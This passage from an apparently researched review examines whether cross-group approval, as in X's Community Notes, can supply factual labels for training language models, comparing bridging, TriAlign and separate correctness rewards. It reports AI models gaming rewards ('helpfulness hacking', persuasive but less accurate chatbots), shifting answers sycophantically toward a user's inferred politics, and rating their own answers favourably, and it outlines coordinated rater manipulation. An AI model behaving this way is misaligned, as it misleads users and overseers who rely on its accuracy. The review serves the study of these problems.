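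For example, suppose a note's many raters all have a factor of 0.5 and all call it helpful, and that μ + i_u is 0.35 for each of them. The note's own terms must supply the remaining 0.65, so i_n + 0.5f_n = 0.65. The combination with the lowest penalty is an intercept of 0.29 and a factor of 0.72, so the note fails both tests even though every rater called it helpful. With equal penalties, its intercept would have been 0.52 and X would have shown it.

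### Bridging in the two-question example

Now suppose the system has placed group A at −0.5 and group B at 0.5, and raters approve the answer they chose and reject the other. If μ + i_u is still 0.35 and we ignore the small effect of the penalties, the scores are as follows.

| Answer | Group A approves | Group B approves | Factor | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, true | 30% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
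| Question 1, false | 70% | 20% | −0.5 | 0.10 |
| Question 2, true | 70% | 20% | −0.5 | 0.10 |
| Question 2, false | 30% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.20 |

None of the four answers passes. Group A's size no longer lets its misconception about question 1 win, because the line runs through each group's average rating regardless of group size. But the true answer, which most of group B supports, also fails. The same happens on question 2 with the groups reversed. At these positions, an answer passes only if the two groups' approval rates average more than 75% and differ by less than 50 points. A false answer that 90% of both groups believed would pass easily, with an intercept of 0.55.

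Max-min agreement is a simpler bridging rule for groups that the developer has already defined. It ranks each statement by its approval rate in the group where approval is lowest. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), Konya, Thorburn and colleagues used it alongside the Community Notes formula with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. A language model polished the highest-scoring statements, and every final statement had at least 84% agreement on each side. The statements were mostly demands and shared aims, for which agreement was the goal.

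Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, which compares the groups' rewards, max-min agreement compares their approval rates, so it does not need an arbitrary zero point. It still ranks the true answer first on question 1 (30% against 20%) and the false answer first on question 2. Konya and colleagues point out that with many groups, one group's low approval estimate, which may be wrong, can exclude a statement that has support on both sides of the main divide.

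### More than one line of disagreement

X's formula places everyone on a single axis, which mostly corresponds to left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether one axis was enough by refitting the model to 212.9 million ratings. They then used a later release of the data to compare how well models with different numbers of axes predicted held-out ratings.

| Viewpoint axes | Typical prediction error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
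|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.289 |

The second axis clearly helped, but the third added almost nothing. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine are furthest from its centre. To check that the axis didn't only reflect those two topics, they estimated raters' positions from other topics alone. Two-dimensional positions still predicted ratings of COVID-19 and Ukraine notes much better than one-dimensional ones, although this test could not confirm that the second axis was institutional trust.

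This axis matters for factual labels because many corrections rely on an official source. A note citing a health agency might persuade people on the left and right who trust the agency, but not those on either side who don't. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those closest to the centre of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it.

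Adding the second axis to the formula would show that one side supports these notes, but it would not be enough to publish more of them, because their intercepts are low in both versions. X would then have to decide whether to require agreement across both divides, which is stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which is looser.

### Accurate notes that readers never see

Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 10.85% of the notes in their data. The rate was 27.2% for notes on scams, 9.0% for COVID-19 and vaccines, 7.4% for elections and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. The unpublished notes include poor ones that X was right to withhold. The Center for Countering Digital Hate looked only at accurate notes on the 2024 US presidential election and found that users never saw 74% of them (cited in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, 2025).

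Simulations can measure the losses more directly, because the researcher knows which notes are helpful. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), X's published algorithm withheld 1.3% of the helpful notes when 2,000 simulated raters each rated all 2,000 notes. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, the algorithm withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes under every condition tested.

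Preference data would make this problem worse. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it, whereas MultiPref has four raters per pair. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the penalties also pull a note's intercept towards zero when it has few ratings. A developer would need more votes on each pair, from raters who had judged enough of the same pairs to show which of them usually disagree.

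Estimates of the accuracy of approved notes vary. One study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines found 97% entirely accurate. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), an AI-based checker disputed the correctness of 14.0% of the health notes that raters had found helpful. Two experts reviewed 89 disputed notes and found recurring faults, such as sources that did not support the claim, so approval across groups does not guarantee that anyone checked the source.

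A note's status can also change after X shows it. Chuai and colleagues followed 437,396 notes written between late 2022 and mid-2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later lost their helpful status and disappeared. This happened more often on posts about health or politics. Displaying a note attracted many new ratings, and raters whose past votes differed from the author's became more negative. A factual label based on note status could therefore depend on the day a developer downloaded the data.

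### Coordinated and careless raters

Bridging is harder to manipulate than a simple vote, because extra votes from one side add little. But the system infers viewpoints from past ratings, so a coordinated group can build rating histories that make its accounts look like opponents, then have them all approve the same note. Selvam and colleagues simulated this on recent notes using real data from X, and estimated that fewer than ten such ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. Their calculation covered only the core formula, and X has other defences. One added since then recalculates a note's score using only ratings from people X asked to rate it, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much.

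Blocking good notes may be easier. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, once about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they knew to be helpful, the algorithm published no helpful notes. X filters out raters who often disagree with notes' final status, but at that share the bad raters had changed the status itself. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) warns that judging raters by their agreement with the final status also encourages honest raters to conform, and proposes weighting raters by reliability instead.

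A developer who assigns pairs of answers to paid raters has more control because the raters can't choose which answers they rate. This removes much of the opportunity for targeted manipulation but doesn't address sincere misconceptions.

### Using the intercept as a reward

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes training language models to write notes with high intercepts, a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a note, and the developer would calculate the note's intercept from those predictions and use it as the reward.

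X compares each note's intercept with a fixed threshold and can leave a post without a note. When the intercept is used as a reward, reinforcement learning instead compares answers with one another, so an answer with an intercept of 0.20 is rewarded more than one with 0.10, even though both are far below the threshold. In the two-question example, the language model would learn the true answer to question 1 and the false answer to question 2, which the threshold had blocked. A panel split evenly between the groups would produce the same results.

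Li and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking", or settle on bland text that offends nobody. Research on persuasion suggests the first risk is real. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), using a reward model made chatbots 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The evidence on blandness is more reassuring. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that vaguer statements did not win broader support in four online consultations, although the people who wrote them were not trained to maximise a score, as a model would be.

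X has since tried something close to the proposal. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated writer that uses two versions of the Grok language model, one trained further on what raters had found helpful. In June 2026 this writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed. This is strong evidence that an AI system can learn to win approval across viewpoints, but Miller and colleagues judged the notes by their ratings and did not independently check their accuracy.

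The system also relies heavily on abstaining. Its writers can decline to draft a note, and other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. In the largest feed, which had 682,889 posts, the system submitted notes on 8,981, and raters approved notes on 946 of those.

Research and careful wording may be enough to win approval from opposing groups without training on ratings. Li and Bakker built an AI note writer from existing models that searched the web before drafting, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average, with the smallest advantage on the right. The AI notes also cited more credible sources. This writer could also decline to write a note, and did so for about 36% of the posts it examined.

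There appears to be no published experiment that used the intercept as a reward for general factual answers and then measured their accuracy.

### When a model has to answer

In *Rescuing Counterspeech*, Peng and Grimmelmann (2024) defend withholding corrections that only one group approves. Suppose group A is inclined to believe a false post and group B is not. They argue that a correction only group B approves will not change minds in group A, so little is lost by withholding it. A correction only group A approves will probably reinforce the falsehood, so withholding it avoids that harm.

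The argument fits a system meant to persuade people who already believe a false claim. It is weaker for undecided readers, and for members of group A who would accept the correction even though most of their group would not. Withholding a correction can also mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate.

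Community Notes can show nothing on a post because it only has to decide whether to add a correction. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), X does not display notes confirming that a post is accurate, however highly people rate them. A chatbot asked a factual question has to respond, even if only to say that it doesn't know.

Whether refusing is better than guessing depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer and c for a refusal. In the two-question example, refusing both questions gives a total penalty of 2c. Choosing the answer with the higher intercept gets one question right and one wrong, for a total of 1, so refusing is better if c is below 0.5. That is plausible for a question about mixing medicines, where a wrong answer could be far worse than none. But if the language model already gave the true answer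 90% of the time on both questions, leaving it unchanged would give an expected total penalty of only 0.2, and refusing would be better only if c were below 0.1.

Rewarding refusals for the approval they receive would create the same problem as max-min training in the election case, where an evasive answer could beat the one naming Biden. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) addresses a similar incentive in training models to be politically balanced. Its reward depends on both helpfulness and balance, as rated by an AI judge, and an unhelpful answer earns nothing. This discourages evasion, but a helpful-sounding false answer could still score well.

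Cross-group approval is easier to justify when the question is how to discuss a political issue. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated AI responses on 20 contested issues, and on every issue at least one response had an approval score above 0.60 from both sides. Approval from both sides is a good reason to think people will accept a response as fair, but this use of approval is closer to Coyne's authority role than to evidence about a fact.

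For factual labels, a developer could keep X's threshold and use bridging to decide which pairs to train on. Neither question in the example would meet the threshold, so the developer would leave both out, and the language model would keep whatever it had learned from other sources. This applies Peng and Grimmelmann's defence to the label instead of the answer. It prevents a one-sided misconception from overwriting a fact the model has learned, but it also prevents a well-informed group from correcting the model's errors.

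## Holding facts fixed while other preferences vary

Bridging leaves a factual question unsettled whenever the groups disagree about it. A developer who already knows the answer doesn't need the groups to agree, and can reward the true answer for every group while letting each group's preferences affect only how the model explains it.

### The truth-invariance condition

Nguyen and colleagues call this goal truth-invariant alignment. Suppose a question has the true answer y*, and the model gives the answer a_g to a user from group g. The model must meet two conditions:

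1. Truth(a_g) = Truth(a_h) = y* for any two groups g and h, where Truth(a) is the factual conclusion of an answer.
2. a_g fits the preferences of group g, such as a friendly tone or step-by-step reasoning.

The first condition requires the groups to receive the same conclusion and requires that conclusion to be right. The reward in their training method, TriAlign, treats these as separate terms:

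reward for group g = T_g + λ_pref · P_g − λ_cons · |T_g − T̄|

- T_g is 1 if the answer's conclusion is correct and 0 if it is not.
- P_g measures how well the answer fits the group's preferences.
- T̄ is the average of T over all the groups answering the same question, so the last term penalises a group for departing from the average.
- λ_pref and λ_cons set the weights of the last two terms.

The table applies this to question 1 of the two-question example, with λ_cons at 1 and style left out.

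| Answers given | Group A's reward | Group B's reward | Consistency penalty for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A false, B true | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is zero when both groups get the true answer and when both get the false one, so on its own it would not prevent group B from adopting group A's misconception. Only the correctness term rewards the true answer, and the developer needs to know that answer to calculate it. If the developer used the majority label as the answer, TriAlign would train the model to give both groups the false answer to question 1.

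A large penalty can also work against a correct minority. Suppose one of eight groups gets the true answer and the other seven get the false one. The correct answer earns 1 − 0.875λ_cons and each false answer earns −0.125λ_cons, so the correct answer has the lowest reward of the eight if λ_cons is above about 1.33.

### How well TriAlign works

Nguyen and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. They defined 75 social groups from 14 characteristics, including age, religion and occupation, and used language models to write descriptions of people in each group. For each question, eight copies of the model answered users from different groups. A language model compared the answers and gave each copy feedback on where it contradicted the others, and the copies could then revise their answers, for up to four rounds. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the results, giving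 more weight to answers with higher rewards. They also added a term based on Nash welfare, which was meant to stop the best-served groups from dominating.

The table shows results on TruthfulQA. "Worst group" is the accuracy for the group that received the least accurate answers, and "fit" is how often the answers matched the group's preferred style.

| Method | Worst group, preferences unstated | Fit | Worst group, preferences stated | Fit |
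|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.7% | 41.2% | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Answer first, personalise afterwards | 73.5% | 40.2% | 75.5% | 45.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 54.5% | 77.9% | 74.5% |
| TriAlign | 78.9% | 55.2% | 84.5% | 75.5% |

When the prompt didn't state the user's preferences, TriAlign raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points, but ordinary fine-tuning on the best answers achieved almost all of that gain. TriAlign's advantage was clearer when the prompt stated the preferences. It did not always make the groups more equal than simpler methods. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, its worst group was 7.4 points below its average when preferences were stated, compared with 3.3 points for ordinary fine-tuning.

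A much simpler two-step method needs no training. The model answers without seeing the user's description, then rewrites the answer for that user. This improved accuracy but lost much of the personal style. The published accuracy figures for this method on TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro are identical when preferences are unstated, so one set may be a copying error. The same trade-off appears on AIME25, a mathematics competition. With preferences stated, the two-step method averaged 48.2% accuracy and TriAlign 46.7%, but the two-step answers fitted the user's preferences only 18% of the time, compared with 70% for TriAlign.

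These tests provide little evidence about real disagreements between groups. The researchers used GPT-4o both to choose the style each simulated person would prefer and to judge whether the answers matched it, so the fit scores may partly reflect stereotypes. The preferences concerned tone, structure and level of detail, not values. The training groups included people on the political left and right, but the researchers tested only six groups, defined by gender and social class. It is therefore unknown whether TriAlign would give opposing partisans the same answer about a disputed election.

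### Separate rewards for correctness and preference

A developer can also keep an ordinary reward model and add a separate score for correctness, in line with Coyne's advice to rate different dimensions separately. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built such a system, RewardAgent, in *Agentic Reward Modeling*. A language model first selects the checks a prompt needs. One check covers facts and another covers explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The system then adds the results to the score from a reward model trained on human preferences, with every weight set to 1.

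The researchers tested the system on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two sets of answer pairs that include differences in factual accuracy. Removing the factual check reduced the system's accuracy from 73.1% to 54.0% on RM-Bench and from 68.2% to 52.9% on JudgeBench.

Adding the scores may not correct a misconception that the preference model has already learned. In the two-question example, the true answer to question 1 trails by 0.85 in group A's votes, and the true answer to question 2 trails by 1.39 in group B's. A correctness bonus of 1 changes these gaps to +0.15 and −0.39. If the language model starts with even odds and τ is 0.1, group A now gets the true answer 82% of the time, but group B still gets the false one 98% of the time. To correct every misconception, the bonus has to exceed the largest gap that any of them has produced.

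A developer could avoid choosing that weight by using preferences only to rank answers that pass the factual check. Alternatively, the developer could remove factual differences from the preference data. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers that are about equally accurate and helpful but differ in how well they suit a particular user. A preference model trained on pairs like these would have no factual errors to learn from. *PrefDisco* (2025) scores correctness and personal fit separately, since the same correct answer can suit different users when explained differently.

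Other systems turn personalisation on and off. In *PersonaDual*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer in either an objective or a personalised mode. During training, the model answered each question several times in both modes, and the mode with the higher average reward became more likely. The trained model's average accuracy on five sets of factual and reasoning questions was 54.0% with irrelevant user descriptions and 54.7% without any. The untrained model scored 46.0% with the same descriptions.

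Relevant descriptions raised PersonaDual's accuracy to 57.5%, but GPT-4o had written them to suit each question, so they may have contained hints. Sun and colleagues' repair similarly works inside the model, removing the effect of a user's history when it could make a factual answer less accurate. Both methods depend on correctly identifying factual questions.

### Deciding which questions are factual

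TriAlign's largest gain was on StereoSet, which tests whether a model avoids stereotypes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 42.1% to 77.8% when preferences were not stated. Nguyen and colleagues treated the test's preferred answers as universal truths, but choosing the less stereotyped description of a person is partly a matter of values. A developer may have good reasons to want the same behaviour for every user, but rewarding these answers then enforces a policy as well as a fact.

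Even in medicine, it can be hard to separate facts from judgments. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) took the criteria that physicians use to grade chatbot answers and had three AI models label them as factual, procedural or normative. The models labeled 71% to 91% of the criteria as normative, depending on the model, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.43).

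If the developer classes a value judgment as a fact, the correctness term imposes one view on everyone. Classing a fact as a value judgment means each group can keep its misconception. For a mixed question, such as the earlier one about tap water, the correctness term should cover only the factual part.

### The political lean of truthfulness training

A correctness term can also affect answers that it was not meant to judge. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of the Pythia model and four datasets, which covered scientific facts, facts about people and places, common misconceptions and obvious everyday truths. They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.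 The left-leaning statements received the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The researchers had removed the few explicitly political examples from the training data, so those could not explain the left lean. They also tested whether the lean arose because true statements and left-leaning statements used similar wording, but this seemed to explain it for only one of the four datasets. Ordinary reward models trained on human preferences leaned left too.

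Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a left lean is unavoidable. He reasons that an honest model should follow the best evidence, and that some beliefs contradicting it, such as climate change denial, are more common on the far right. This could explain a lean on disputed facts. It explains less convincingly why Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained models leaned furthest left on labour unions and favoured right-leaning statements on the death penalty. Facts alone cannot settle those disputes, which are largely about values.

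Later research suggests the lean may partly come from the underlying language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favoured different values even when the preference data and training were identical. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The study did not measure left-right politics. But all of Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained models came from the Pythia family, so they could not separate the effect of truthfulness training from a lean specific to Pythia.

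Newer language models still lean left on standard political tests, but the result depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All leaned left when the prompt gave no information about the user. When the user appeared to be a conservative Republican, the answers shifted right, and the models that had leaned furthest left tended to shift most. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) also notes that earlier tests overstated the lean. It examines economic questions where published research shows whether one thing raises or lowers another. These questions suit factual labels better than opinion tests do, because researchers can count the errors that favour each side instead of treating any political lean as a mistake.

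None of these studies repeated the 2024 experiment with newer reward models. Still, that experiment is a reason to be cautious about training a general "truthfulness" score and applying it to every prompt. A correctness term that applies only to factual questions and compares each answer with a specific reference has less scope to affect opinions about unions or the death penalty.

### Verified references and expert raters

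The simplest source for the correctness term is a reference set of questions with verified answers, but even widely used sets contain errors. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten standard test sets. It also warns that translating a question can change which answer is correct. An error in the reference set is particularly hard to notice after truth-invariant training, because every group receives the same false answer and there is no disagreement between groups to reveal it.

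Training can fail when enough references are wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that five newer training algorithms were no more robust to wrong labels than the standard one, including in tests where half the labels were wrong. That is far above the usual error rate for verified references, but majority labels have the same error rate in the two-question example.

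References can also go out of date. An answer key naming Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president was correct in 2017 and wrong a year later. When auditing claims that an automatic checker had rejected, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) separated real errors from conflicts between guideline versions. A reference also can't settle every question. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an audit called HLE-Verified that sorted questions into verified, revised and uncertain. A developer could leave the uncertain questions out of the correctness term.

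Experts can judge questions that no reference covers, but they often disagree. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians whether AI answers to medical questions were correct. Agreement between pairs of physicians averaged a kappa of 0.61, even though they could see a reference answer. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, though many of those cases involved judgments of quality rather than fact.

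Borgohain and Mariathas found that removing the votes of the seven most unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context and ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer questions should therefore reduce disagreement, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

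Experts may agree more when they assess a specific piece of evidence. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), medical experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.51 on whether statements were factual but 0.76 on whether a given passage supported a statement. Assessing specific evidence works only if relevant evidence exists. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts assessed five medical claims using the same research abstracts and still did not agree. In 20 of the 25 judgments, the expert found no relevant abstract.

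Professional status does not guarantee the right knowledge either, as the Philadelphia court reporters' trouble with Black English showed.

### Automatic fact-checking

Automatic checkers usually split an answer into claims, search for evidence on each one and have a language model decide whether the evidence supports the claim. They can check far more answers than people can, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) says they are often too slow to score answers during reinforcement learning. RewardAgent saves time by checking only the claims on which two answers differ.

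Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced five methods for training models to be more factual and compared them on one eight-billion-parameter model. None substantially improved on the original model, and two reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18 and 25 points. The rewards often favoured length, brevity or format. One reward counted any supported claim as a success, so a model could get a higher reward by adding facts unrelated to the question. The researchers used less training than the original studies, which may have reduced the benefits.

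They also checked 300 of the automatic verdicts by hand. Where both human checkers agreed, the automatic checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. When its search found no support for a true claim, it gave that claim the same label as a false one. This is a serious problem when the raters who are correct are a minority with specialised knowledge. For example, if little has been written online about a dialect's grammar, the checker may reject the correct reading of a sentence.

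A similar imbalance appears in political fact-checking. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini identified 92% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, but only 52% of those rated true or mostly true. Larger models may do better, but searching the web does not always help. RewardAgent's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 68.2% to 60.7% when it used a search engine instead of the language model's own knowledge, perhaps because some results were irrelevant. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models with reasoning and web search still needed carefully selected evidence, which came from fact-checks that people had already published.

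In medicine, Philipp and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, among the best AI judges, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as individual physicians did (a kappa of 0.69 compared with 0.71). But four of the five models that judged their own answers rated them more favourably than models from other families did. As questions got harder, physicians more often declined to judge, whereas seven of the nine AI judges almost never declined.

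These results suggest using automatic checks to reduce the experts' workload rather than to replace them. A developer could accept the automatic verdict when the evidence clearly supports one answer and contradicts the other, and send the remaining pairs to an expert along with the sources found. If the expert cannot settle a pair, the developer can leave it out of the correctness term so training does not impose the same guess on every group.
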